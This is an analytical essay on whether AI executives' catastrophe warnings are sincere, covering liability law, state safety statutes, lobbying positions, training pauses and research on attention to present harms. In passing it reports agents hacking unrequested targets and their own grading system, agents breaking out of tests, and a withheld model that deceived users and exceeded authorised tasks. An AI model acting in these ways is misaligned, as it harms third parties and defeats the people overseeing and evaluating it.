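A bookkeeper who loses her job to software has no claim against its developer. The law treats the loss as part of ordinary competition unless an employer broke a contract or discriminated. The size and certainty of the loss make no difference, so the developer's legal costs do not rise with the number of redundancies.

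Misinformation is also hard to sue over, especially when it names no one. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters could identify the statement, its source and its victim, but a Georgia court still ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement. A reader who trusts the news a little less each year would have a weaker case, because they could identify none of these.

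Discrimination is a useful exception. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts tenant, learned from an email that a screening service had turned her down for a flat. She and others sued the screening company, SafeRent, under fair housing law. SafeRent settled in 2024 for more than $2 million and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with housing vouchers. The case succeeded because Louis knew about the software, an existing law forbade the harm, and many tenants could pool their claims. Companies can be made to pay for biased screening, but few rejected tenants learn that software played a part.

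If the neglect claim is right, companies should have changed least where nobody can sue. Their announcements fit this prediction, since they include limits for teenagers but nothing similar for displaced workers. The comparison is unfair, though, because OpenAI can shorten a child's session with a software update but could hardly protect bookkeepers without making its product worse at bookkeeping. It would be fairer to compare what companies spend on retraining funds, research on job losses and early warnings to affected industries, if they published those figures.

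### Laws that ask for reports on catastrophe

Legislation can create a cost where lawsuits don't, and it also influences what companies write about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

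The deaths in the suits against OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting all fall outside this definition. Sixty suicides in separate households would not count as a single incident, even if the same chatbot contributed to all of them. The Medicare breach would probably not have been a reportable safety incident either, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

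New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the governor then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from January 2027 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. California gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents.

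| Law | Harm it addresses | Who can enforce it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophes | State attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophes | State attorney general | January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots' effects on users, especially minors and people at risk of suicide | Injured users | January 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Sexual images, real or fake, published without consent | Prosecutors; the FTC, for platforms that fail to remove them | May 2025 for publishers, May 2026 for platforms |

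A developer that obeys SB 53 will publish many pages about biological weapons and loss of control, whatever its leaders believe. Since the law took effect in January 2026, such documents have therefore been poor evidence of either sincere fear or a wish to distract. Earlier work, such as Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, is better evidence. Companies can still report on bias, but a compliance team with limited time will start with what it has to file.

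There is a good argument for dividing the work this way, since courts can deal with a death that a family can trace to its cause. The judgment-proof problem gives a legislature more reason to set rules for catastrophes in advance. But this division leaves out harms that are too diffuse for a court and too gradual for SB 53. The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, solve part of the tracing problem. They treat software as a product, cover bystanders as well as buyers, and let a court presume that a defect caused the damage when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. They provide no compensation for discrimination alone or for wages lost to a cheaper machine.

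## What executives say, lobby for and give up

Executives choose what to say, what to lobby for and which products to cancel, so these choices are better evidence of whether they intend to distract than the safety documents that SB 53 requires. They made many choices of all three kinds in the autumn of 2026.

### The warnings of September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive then took a milder position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must make models more capable at a slower rate so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026).

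Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had started to help build the next generation of AI, which might soon exceed people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

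Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. The second step may be illegal without government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver.

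Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, reported that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators and that Musk also backed the call to slow the AI race. Altman said the shift towards safety would have a downside, but he thought it worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

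Nobody in this group offered to stop. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. None of these would obviously help a tenant rejected by biased software.

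### What the companies stood to gain

Critics suspected a commercial purpose within days, but they disagreed about which one.

Some saw the warnings as advertising, as Ryan Calo had after the extinction statement. Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that the warnings present the companies' work as so important that it demands unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) makes a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The economist Dean Baker thinks the warnings are aimed at investors, who were growing sceptical just as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In *The Big Whine*, Baker (2026) compares the executives to a fertiliser company that announces its product causes cancer and keeps shipping it.

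Others think the companies want to shape the rules. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the private-investment data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest companies are building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors and using safety as the reason. Hürriyet Daily News ran a version of the story as *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026). Some on the political right make the same charge. The full headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, for example, calls Amodei's fears convenient for crushing his competition.

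Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, makes a more careful version of this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Amodei means what he writes, but observes that all of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic. A law requiring the tests Anthropic already runs would cost its rivals more than Anthropic. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who does the same work alongside its staff for a fifth of that pay will sooner or later apply for one. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offers as a precedent, work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

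Baker suspects that the companies also want protection from lawsuits. Long before AI killed everyone, he reasons, it might destroy a bank's records or disrupt a city's traffic lights, and the victims' claims would bankrupt the company responsible. Under the judgment-proof problem, a company can't lose more than its assets, however much harm it causes, and a legal shield would protect those assets too.

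The third alleged motive is distraction. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that exist today, including military systems that already help to kill people. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the agency's report on ABC News, lists the subjects she thinks the conversation had turned away from: the environmental impact of data centres, mass surveillance, warfare and uncontrolled hacking incidents. Hacking is an odd item on the list, because Amodei's essay is based on a hacking incident. That incident was mainly a competitor's, though he adds that Anthropic had less severe ones.

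In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept), Lennard (2026) finds the timing of executives' warnings about AI suspicious. The warnings came as opposition to data centres was spreading across party lines and New York was banning AI from classrooms. She declines to guess what the executives believe, but argues that such talk is "highly convenient" for them either way. That may be true of many sincere statements, so it doesn't establish intent.

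AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decisions, alleges that AI companies point to enormous future harms as a strategy to make present ones look small. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the companies with cigarette makers, who from 1953 answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He cites European Commission documents from 2021 that do not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president repeated the language of the extinction statement, and she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

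ChatGPT appeared between those dates, which could explain why officials became more alarmed even if the companies had no strategy. The AI Act that passed in 2024 kept its rules on hiring and credit and added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The industry therefore ended up with more rules than the original draft contained, although the Commission has since proposed delaying some of the older ones. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a plan. He suspects that they noticed how well the message worked and kept using it.

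He points out that even nuclear power companies, which know about catastrophic risk, always played it down. This comparison can count against his argument, because if frightening people about a product were good for business, some earlier industry would probably have discovered it.

The three motives also imply different behaviour, so lobbying records can help to separate them. A company that wants rules to keep out rivals needs those rules to pass. One that wants a distraction needs only the discussion, and does best if no rules follow. A company that wants publicity needs customers to be impressed, but not so worried that they stop buying.

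### Whether the fear is real

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects all three stories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first point he uses a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. The 1,580 respondents, mostly academics, had presented papers at large AI conferences and answered in 2024. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. These figures make it hard to dismiss the worry as corporate marketing. They don't show that outsiders are as worried as executives, which would require asking both groups the same question. People who fear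 AI may also be more willing to fill in a survey about its dangers.

Outsiders also disagree with one another. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, thinks AI has many real risks, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) he calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and says the constant focus on them has made matters worse. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, have become prominent campaigners on catastrophic risk. LeCun says he isn't worried. He is the only one of the three with a product to advertise, because he is the only one who runs an AI company, worth $3 billion by Alexander's account.

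People who quit are more persuasive than people who fill in surveys, because they give something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though he could have lost $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. Neither man's sacrifice is much evidence about the executives who stayed.

Alexander has good evidence for the second point, at least about Amodei. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei discussed strategy on dangerous AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. A 62-page record of the conversation survives. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he worried about an arms race between companies and hoped they could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories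 form a coalition that would eventually work with an international body.

That is close to what Amodei asked for nine years later. Hedley told the New Yorker that at the time Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" Brockman was the most commercially minded person in the room, and he saw no money in warning about an arms race, which suggests the warning was not a commercial strategy.

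The early record is stronger evidence of sincerity than the recent essay, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If 90% of sincere leaders and 60% of cynical ones would issue a warning like the one in September, hearing it raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to only 60%. Hardly any cynics would record such worries years before they had something to sell. If 20% of sincere leaders and 2% of cynical ones would have left a record like Amodei's, finding it raises the probability from 50% to 91%.

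Altman's record is harder to explain, whether one sees his warnings as advertising or as sincere. He warned about superhuman AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed. By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay about the coming age of intelligence didn't mention extinction. He would hardly have dropped the warnings while raising billions if they were advertising. But if his public statements followed only his own assessment of the danger, it's unclear why he became so calm as his company grew, and so alarmed again when regulators and lawsuits arrived.

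The heads of bigger technology companies mostly dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips and has perhaps gained more than anyone from the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven. Their lack of warnings is evidence against the theory that warnings sell AI. It is weaker evidence against the theory that companies warn of extinction to bring about rules that limit competition, because Amazon and Nvidia sell to all the competing laboratories and would lose business if rules left fewer of them.

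According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg asked Musk in 2014 to tone down his warnings about AI, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. So at least one executive thought that talk of dangerous AI would bring regulation that would be bad for business.

The warnings did hurt the companies, which gives some support to Alexander's claim that the plot would be foolish. AI shares fell in the days after the warnings, as Lennard notes, though other news could have moved the market. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax, so the companies were annoying a government they depend on. Florida was already using OpenAI's warnings against it in court. Still, companies do adopt foolish strategies, and a strategy can be bad for the industry but good for the firm that is ahead. Alexander's third point is a stronger argument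 against a joint plan by all the companies than against opportunism by one of them.

Executives can be opportunistic without lying. Amodei has held his fear since at least 2013, but a company still decides when to publicise a fear and which remedies to propose. The Associated Press reports that the companies used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed fresh capital. The Hugging Face incident is an equally good explanation of the timing. Both could have played a part, and an executive might not know which mattered more.

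Honest concern about the future also doesn't imply any particular attitude to present harms. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer, thinks AI companies are far too reckless about superintelligence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) insists that states must stay free to regulate the most advanced models, but he sees room for federal law to override them on what he calls ordinary regulatory questions, "such as content labeling, deepfakes or child safety". He has no AI product to protect from lawsuits over fake images; he just thinks they matter less than superintelligence. An executive with the same priorities would pass all of Alexander's tests and might still spend too little on protecting the women in Grok's pictures.

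### Which bills the companies fought

If executives were using talk of catastrophe to distract from present harms, their companies should be friendlier to bills about catastrophe than to bills about children's use of chatbots, fake images or copyright. A company that only wants to avoid costs would resist expensive rules on any subject and accept cheap ones. A company run by people who sincerely fear catastrophe would accept costly rules on that risk, but could take any position on the other bills.

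| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: California SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Google and Meta opposed; Musk supported |
| Catastrophe: California SB 53, 2025 | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Endorsed | Meta called it a positive step once signed |
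| Catastrophe: New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed once signed | Called an early version too broad; welcomed once signed | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund a campaign against its sponsor |
| Catastrophe: federal law, 2026 | Calls for regulation and independent testing before release | Proposes a law with five elements | Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan |
| Chatbots and minors: California, 2025–26 | Praised SB 243 once signed; then backed a ballot measure with Common Sense Media | No prominent position | Trade groups for Meta and Google fought AB 1064, a stricter bill |
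| Fake images and voices, 2024–25 | Backed a California bill on labelling AI-made media and the federal NO FAKES Act | No prominent position | Google, Meta and X backed the Take It Down Act |
| Copyright, since 2023 | Argues that training on protected work is fair use | Argues the same | Google and Meta argue the same |
| Liability for catastrophes: Illinois, 2026 | Backed a bill to limit it | Opposed that bill | |

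OpenAI's behaviour in August 2024 was nearly the opposite of what we would expect if AI companies used talk of catastrophe to distract from near-term harms. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass casualties and let the state sue those that did not. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author that it would slow innovation and that such rules should be federal. That same month, OpenAI wrote in support of the labelling bill, which dealt with deceptive images, though this bill would have required little change from OpenAI because it was already adding hidden labels to its pictures. The governor vetoed SB 1047, and the labelling bill died without a final vote.

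Cost also explains many of the companies' other positions. Copyright could be the most expensive present harm because it affects everything a model learns from, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all take the same side on it. The Take It Down Act required little of large platforms, which already removed some sexual images on request. X supported it in January 2025, less than a year before Grok produced sexual images in large numbers.

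Companies often praise a law after it passes, so the word "welcomed" in the table deserves little weight. Political donations are more revealing. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the main donors to Leading the Future, the political fund behind the campaign against the RAISE Act's sponsor. He gave as a private citizen, but he was paying to defeat a politician for regulating the kind of risk that OpenAI's chief executive warns about.

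Altman's position has changed with circumstances. In 2023 he suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license powerful models. In 2025, under a government that disliked regulation, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was again calling for independent tests before release.

OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels fits the distraction claim better. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had argued to European officials that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk, a category meant for uses such as hiring and credit. It had made that argument in 2022, and Altman signed the extinction statement a few weeks before the report appeared. So OpenAI warned publicly about extinction after lobbying privately against rules on present harms. But the company later also opposed a serious California bill on catastrophic harm,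 which undercuts the claim. A critic could reply that OpenAI wanted to delay all regulation by moving the discussion to a danger too distant for anyone to legislate on yet. The record doesn't rule this out, but a dislike of regulatory costs explains its opposition in both cases without any such plan.

The Illinois bill is the best test of Baker's suspicion about lawsuits. According to WIRED in April 2026, the bill would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. By supporting it, OpenAI was asking to pay less for catastrophes, which fits the rival claim and is hard to reconcile with a deep fear of them. Anthropic opposed the bill. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that complying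 with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than Congress. He had also publicly opposed the 2025 attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, which would have blocked laws about chatbots and children as well as catastrophe.

Anthropic's record fits sincere concern better than OpenAI's does, with two reservations. First, SB 53 mostly required documents that Anthropic was already publishing, so supporting the bill required little new work and may have raised its rivals' costs, as Karpf would expect. Second, the table lists little from Anthropic on children or fake images, where its business is less exposed, and on copyright, which does affect its business, it takes the same position as everyone else.

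Bills in Congress now offer a harder test of AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without being told to. If it had been in force in June 2026, OpenAI might have had to pay for the Medicare breach. A company that lobbied hard for that clause would be accepting more responsibility for both present and future harms.

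### Two pauses and a shelved model

A developer gives up more by stopping work than by making statements or sending lobbying letters. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

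OpenAI also gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had released the flattering version of ChatGPT despite its testers' doubts. This time a bad test result stopped a launch, so either the company's priorities or the consequences of a mistake had changed.

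OpenAI's incentives had certainly changed by late September, when it was facing Florida's lawsuit, inquiries by other states and the aftermath of two break-ins by its agents. An agent that deceives its user or exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for a business that wants to give it access to email and bank accounts. The decision shows that OpenAI will make a real sacrifice over a model's behaviour, but an executive worried about losing customers and being sued would have made it as readily as one worried about human extinction.

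The setbacks were also temporary. Eleven days is 3% of a year, and the August pause covered only part of the company's training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer for an upgrade. The purpose of the pauses also counts against the distraction claim. Agents that break out of a test and attack other people's computers are an early form of what Amodei fears, and they already harm third parties, including Hugging Face and the Australian agency. Containing them reduces both the future risk and the present harm, and a company trying to keep present harms out of sight would be unlikely to spend money on that.

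Anthropic's sacrifices are harder to check. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing at some near-term sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't. Anthropic has kept its promise about evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six people from METR now have employee-like access, and that the company can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. This answers part of Karpf's objection, but not his point about who pays the evaluators and where they will work next.

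Neither company has given up the race. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that both are preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they can justify only by steadily improving their models. She cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Karpf remarks that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI has postponed its share sale to 2027, but companies do this for many reasons.

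As with the demand to shut data centres, continuing to race is weak evidence of insincerity when stopping alone might change nothing. Umoh notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposes depend on the whole industry agreeing to them. Amodei promises in his first essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That description fits both a common rule and a cartel, since companies that all agree to release models more slowly can each spend less on the next one without losing customers.

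Outsiders could learn more about a company's sincerity from steps between stopping alone and waiting for everybody to stop. Kokotajlo told Mills that the leading companies should stop putting their computing power into better models, which would slow them down whatever Congress did. A company could redirect a tenth of that power, say, and publish the figure. It could also commit in advance to a delay longer than a month, or accept full liability for what its agents do to strangers. Only a sincere company would have a reason to volunteer for any of these steps, since a cynical one would lose just as much by taking them.

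## Whether talk of future risk crowds out present harms

Even if Amodei believes everything he writes about swarms of AI agents, his essays may take up news coverage and legislators' time that would otherwise have gone to fake images or biased software.

*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes two opposing psychological theories about how worry about one risk affects worry about others. Under the *finite pool of worry*, people can only worry so much, so a new danger leaves less worry for the others. The rival theory is that worry spreads, so someone alarmed by one risk becomes more alert to others. Neither theory covers newspapers, legislatures or safety teams, which may have limits of their own.

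### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about future risk crowds out individual readers' concern about present harms. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one experiment.

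One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

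The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

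Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. With so many tests, a few predictions will usually appear to be confirmed by chance, so they also calculated stricter p-values that allow for this. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 clearly pass the stricter test. The 0.18 increase is the opposite of what distraction would produce, because people who had read about extinction became slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause present harms.

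Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so it would be unwise to dismiss the result on that ground alone. A better reason to doubt it is that the third experiment, which had more people, found a small increase. That increase could also be due to chance, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third result is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points. A simple average of the second and third experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. But half of the second sample was British and the third was entirely American, so the headlines may have affected people in the two countries differently.

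People in every group thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if the catastrophe is human extinction. Perhaps people use the top of a ten-point scale for anything very bad.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage. The headlines moved belief in catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point, so not many readers can have become seriously frightened, and someone who really expects to die might lose interest in biased software. People also didn't have to choose between the dangers when rating them, and a person can give both nine out of ten and still write to a senator about only one. Hoes is more careful than the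 paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Research on climate change covers a longer period. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate, although COVID-19 was a far more immediate threat than extinction by AI. However, the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence on the finite pool of worry mixed, and cites studies in which online discussion of climate change and attention to news about it fell during the pandemic. People may therefore read and talk about a problem less while still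 worrying about it. If so with AI, opinion surveys could miss much of the distraction that critics have in mind.

### Attention and money in 2023

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues examine the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They divide it into four supposed effects of such talk, which are more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, a public debate that companies frame around the future, and laws aimed at future AI. For each, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear does. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, though they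 allow that some distraction is possible. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

They rely partly on a check that Erich Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald works on AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction. He complained that both sides were asserting their view without evidence. He looked at five indicators and considered each weak on its own.

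President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models, and members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November better fits the claim that talk of future risk crowds out attention to present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said other international and national bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

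The second was Google searches. Grunewald estimated how interest in 14 topics, critics and organisations changed when searches about existential risk increased, allowing for interest in AI generally. Interest rose in two of them, Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It fell in copyright and, slightly, in AI ethics. He couldn't distinguish the effect on the other ten from zero. But his model assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. Also, most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI.

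His third indicator was how many Twitter followers critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker had. These critics gained followers faster during and after the burst of publicity about extinction, perhaps because journalists wanted somebody to argue the other side.

The fourth was money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under a 2021 grant. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these decisions may reflect their priorities before the extinction statement.

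The last was a comparison with environmentalism, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Grunewald doubted that this showed much, because nearly everyone who cares about local pollution also accepts that climate change is real, whereas many people who work on AI bias don't believe in the extinction risk.

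His check could rule out a sudden collapse of interest in present harms in 2023, but not a slow decline. The new Trump administration revoked the executive order in early 2025, for example, but it did so because it wanted fewer restrictions on AI, not to focus on extinction risk.

### News coverage and new laws

The news covers existential risks from AI much less than critics' complaints might suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them. Harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights problems, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in 32.9%. Of the study's six categories, only environmental damage got less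 coverage than existential risks, at 1.9%.

These figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the articles and paywalls kept many others out of the sample. They are also totals for nearly three years, so they can't show whether stories about bias became rarer when stories about extinction became more common. Coverage of the September 2026 warnings would be a better test, but no known count includes it.

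State legislatures have also concentrated on present harms. In 2025 they passed 144 laws on AI, up from 99 the year before, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, and the best-known laws on frontier safety came from two states, California and New York. Among the bills that Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted by subject, 2.9% concerned frontier or foundation models and 5.4% AI safety, compared with 11.7% for high-risk systems and automated decisions. These counts probably understate the attention to catastrophic risk, because one law on frontier models may take up more of a legislature's time than several on deepfakes. But California passed its frontier safety law, SB 53, in the same session as its laws on companion chatbots and deepfakes.

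*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new AI laws in the first half of 2026, 14 of them on companion chatbots. None was a full frontier safety law, though Illinois was close to enacting one. However, Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against one present harm, discrimination by algorithms, including in Colorado, which greatly narrowed its 2024 law.

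Legislators who dropped discrimination turned mainly to child safety, data centres and consumer protection rather than extinction, so this does not seem to be the crowding out that Gebru and others feared. Brennen suggests that an executive order of December 2025 contributed to the shift, because it threatened states with lawsuits over burdensome AI laws but made exceptions for child safety and data centres. If so, federal pressure was part of the reason legislators moved from discrimination against tenants and job applicants to other present harms.

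Talk of AI's benefits may draw officials' attention away from present harms more than talk of extinction does. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read reports from 18 state committees that study AI. None of the reports discussed AI systems pursuing goals of their own, while 61% discussed discrimination and 44% fraud. But the committees described benefits in more depth than risks, and for agriculture they mentioned no risks. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, similarly argues that participants in six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 passed over present harms by stressing AI's promise, its inevitability and the need to stay ahead of China. This is one researcher's interpretation of a few hearings, two of which were about journalism and election deepfakes.

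Attention to AI has also grown in Congress, where the number of witnesses at hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023 and was still 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Congress has limited time for hearings, so some of this growth may have taken time from subjects unrelated to AI. Richards and colleagues could be right that a new global priority displaces old ones, even if talk of extinction has not displaced talk of biased software.

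Concern about future risk could still displace action on present harms through a political bargain. Congress might pass a law on frontier models and, in exchange for industry support, stop states from making their own AI laws. Rules on deepfakes and chatbots could then disappear even if voters cared about these issues as much as before. Brennen warns that such a federal law would strongly disrupt what states have done. The three main proposals before Congress in December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place, but that could change in negotiations.

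### Money and safety staff

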